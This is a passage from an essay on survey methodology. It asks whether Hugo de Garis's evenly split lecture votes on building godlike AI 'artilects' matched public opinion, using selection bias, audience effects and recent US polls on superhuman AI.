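A larger audience reduces random error but doesn't correct for who chooses to attend. Suppose a population has one Cosmist for every four Terrans, and Cosmists are four times as likely to go to a lecture about artificial brains. The audience will be half Cosmist on average. The vote will vary around 50/50 with 100 listeners and be very close to it with 10,000, although the population is split 20/80. The one-to-four ratio has some support, since Bryson Gillette found that 16% wanted superhuman AI to go ahead under current conditions and 64% did not. If the public were split 10/90, as de Garis originally guessed, Cosmists would have to be nine times as likely to attend to produce an even vote, which is much harder to believe.

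The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, ran a survey with this weakness. *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) reports answers from 14,866 people to questions that accompanied Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. One question, close to de Garis's, was "Do you want there to be superintelligent AI", meaning general intelligence far beyond the human level. A random sample of that size would be accurate to within one percentage point, but these respondents were volunteers who had found a website about the future of AI, so their number is little evidence of how well they represent everyone else.

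### A vote after one speaker's talk

De Garis polled his listeners only after he had spoken to them. At a New York debate on the motion "Don't Trust the Promises of Artificial Intelligence", organised by Intelligence Squared US and the 92nd Street Y, the audience voted both before and after. VICE reported that support for the motion rose from 30% to 59%, opposition fell from 41% to 30%, and the undecided fell from 29% to 11%. Among people who took a side, support rose from 42% to 66%.

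The online voters, by contrast, rejected the motion by 87 votes to 57. The number of votes is small, but the majorities in two audiences for the same debate disagreed.

The Harvard lecture changed opinions less. Of the 89 listeners who completed both surveys, 29 raised their estimate of the risk, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it. The mean estimate rose by about 6 points. The median rose from about 50% to about 70%, but this exaggerates the change because the survey offered only seven broad ranges. The share who put the risk at 40% or more rose from 57% to 65%. These figures are rough because Soares both gave the lecture and co-wrote the study, and about half of the roughly 180 people present are missing from the comparison.

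The people who changed their estimates were mostly newcomers to the subject. Among listeners who had heard a little about it before, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. Among those who had heard a great deal, 22% raised theirs and 3% lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. In 2001, nearly everyone in de Garis's audiences would have been a newcomer to the idea of artilects. After years of public argument, far fewer people would be, and one more talk would presumably change their estimates less.

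A lecture may not change opinion the way public debate would, because de Garis's listeners heard one speaker and a society hears many. He presented both sides, so it isn't obvious which way he pushed his audiences. He could have evenly divided a room that was mostly opposed to building artilects by describing them as gods, or a room of mostly enthusiastic programmers by describing billions of deaths. Both possibilities are consistent with everything he reported.

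Bryson Gillette's survey tested respondents on what AI can already do. Of those with high scores, 72% thought that superhuman AI should never be developed or should wait until it is proven safe, and 13% wanted it to go ahead. Among those with low scores, the figures were 49% and 23%. This suggests that knowing more about AI moves people further from an even split, though better-informed people might also differ in other ways, such as education.

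### Raised hands and assumed machines

If de Garis's listeners voted by raising their hands, they could see how their neighbours and the speaker reacted, and some would have voted as those around them did. Kestin and Soares thought that listeners at Harvard might have felt pressure to report a higher risk after a talk about it, even though the polling was anonymous and done by phone.

When people copy each other's votes, the results tend to be lopsided, with one room going heavily one way and the next room the other. De Garis's results stayed close to the middle, so either there was little copying or he left out the lopsided votes. Listeners might also have hesitated to vote against de Garis's life's work in front of him, which would have raised the Cosmist share at every lecture.

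His question also assumed that artilects could exist. A listener in 2001 who thought them a fantasy could vote yes because it was fun and had no consequences, or no because the whole idea sounded mad, and de Garis would have counted either vote as a position on humanity's future. Fewer people could treat artilects as a fantasy today. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 67% expected someone to develop superhuman AI, 23% thought technical limits or governments would prevent it, and 11% were unsure.

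Offering only two answers can also hide how torn individual voters are. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports a small poll at an Oxford conference in January 2011, which asked participants to spread their probabilities over five outcomes of human-level machine intelligence, from extremely good to extremely bad. The answers clustered at both ends because many of the 35 respondents gave a lot of weight to both extremes, rather than because they had split into two camps. Sandberg and Bostrom warned that their respondents were a self-selected group and that the results deserved "a large grain of salt".

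### What representative surveys find

One older representative survey came out nearly even. The Center for the Governance of AI (2019) had the polling firm YouGov survey 2,000 American adults in June 2018. AI Impacts records that 31% supported developing "high-level machine intelligence" and 27% opposed it. Among people who took a side, the split was 53/47, well inside de Garis's range. The other 42% took neither side, and a yes-or-no vote would have required them to choose. The survey defined the machines as better than the median human at almost all economically relevant tasks, which makes them far less capable than the godlike machines de Garis asked about. The survey is still the best outside support for his votes.

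Recent survey results are lopsided. Bryson Gillette's survey, from autumn 2025, came closest to giving respondents a short lecture before asking their views. It described AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all mental tasks, along with the "enormous benefits" that proponents promise and the "extreme risks" that critics warn of. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 30% said that nobody should ever develop such AI, and another 34% said that it should wait until developers can show it is safe and controllable. Only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible.

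In September 2026, the same firm asked 1,000 registered voters a blunter question, which defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including research, strategy and persuasion. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reported that 58% opposed companies building it. Of the recent questions, this is the closest to de Garis's and has the least lopsided result. If every other voter was in favour, the split would be 42% for and 58% against, similar to the votes in his lectures. If 15% were unsure, it would be 27% to 58%, or about 32/68 among people with an opinion.

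AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) shows how much support for a ban on advanced AI depends on the alternative offered. It surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June 2026, recruiting them from volunteer web panels and weighting the answers to match the electorate. Given a choice between no regulation and a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, 63% chose the ban. When the alternative was mandatory safety standards, only 21% did. De Garis asked his audiences to choose between building and not building, and never offered the option of building under strict rules. He doubted that rules could control an artilect, but his listeners may not have shared that doubt.

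For its September 2026 poll, AP-NORC asked 2,140 adults from a randomly recruited panel about the pace of AI development. Of these, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Another 27% thought the pace about right (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*), so almost everyone gave an answer.

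| Survey | Sample | Question | Result | Unsure or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, Sept–Oct 2025 | 2,000 adults | How should superhuman AI be developed? | 64% never or only once safe; 16% in between; 16% go ahead | about 4% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Temporary ban on stronger AI, or no regulation? | 63% ban; 17% no regulation | 20% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | same | Temporary ban on stronger AI, or mandatory standards? | 21% ban; 66% standards | 13% |
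| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | same | No smarter-than-human AI until companies can show they control it? | 82% agree; 8% disagree | 10% |
| Mousicos, Sept 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | Should companies build superintelligent AI? | 58% oppose | part of the other 42% |
| Labow, Sept 2026 | 2,140 adults | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too fast; 27% about right; 8% too slowly | about 1% |

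Few people want to stop AI development altogether. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offered four positions on what American companies should do. The largest group, 47%, wanted companies to slow down, and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same month, also found a preference for slowing AI over stopping it.

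A question with only two answers need not divide people evenly. In a Fox News poll (Balara 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*), registered voters chose between developing AI carefully to manage the risks and developing it rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. 80% chose careful development and 20% chose rapid development. The wording contributed to this gap, since hardly anyone is against being careful, but the poll does show that ambivalent people will mostly choose the same side if one of the answers suits their doubts.

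### Party lines

So far, Cosmists and Terrans have divided only a little along party lines, though the political parties would be an obvious place for such camps to form. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought that AI was developing too fast, so the parties differed but a majority of each held the same view. The gap nearly disappears on the question of control. The AI Policy Institute found that 84% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans opposed building smarter-than-human AI until companies can demonstrate control of it. In a poll of 750 Republican voters by the advocacy group ARI (2026), 71% wanted the law to require independent security testing of the most advanced systems, and 12% wanted no testing standards.

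Neither party has a clear lead in public trust on AI. Labow reports that 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. That could change quickly if a party took up one side of the debate. The small group in Bryson Gillette's survey that wanted superhuman AI to go ahead leaned Republican, at 47%.

De Garis's listeners were often students, so their votes may not represent society if opinions about AI vary with age. Surveys have found opposite age patterns. AI Policy Institute found that 41% of voters under 35 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those aged 65 or over. Ortutay and Sanders report that people under 30 were more worried than people over 60. The results may differ because the first poll asked about feelings towards AI in general and the second asked about its speed.

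### How far these questions are from his

None of these pollsters asked de Garis's question about humanity and artilects. They mostly asked what companies or the American government should do about systems that people can imagine arriving soon. Someone who wants today's companies to slow down but still hopes that humanity builds artilects in 200 years would look Terran in the polls and vote Cosmist in the lecture hall. The surveys also cover only the United States, while de Garis spent his last years as a professor in China. The Future of Life Institute and ARI both want stricter rules for AI, although AP-NORC, Quinnipiac and Fox News also found opinion leaning that way.

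A population like the one Bryson Gillette surveyed could still split evenly on de Garis's question. The 30% who say "never" would vote no, and the 16% who want to go ahead would vote yes. Most of the remaining 54% would accept superhuman AI once it is safe. For an even split, 34 of those 54 points would have to go to yes. But de Garis told listeners in his question that artilects might decide to wipe out humanity, so people whose condition was safety would have had good reason to vote no. If all of them did, the Terrans would have at least 64%.
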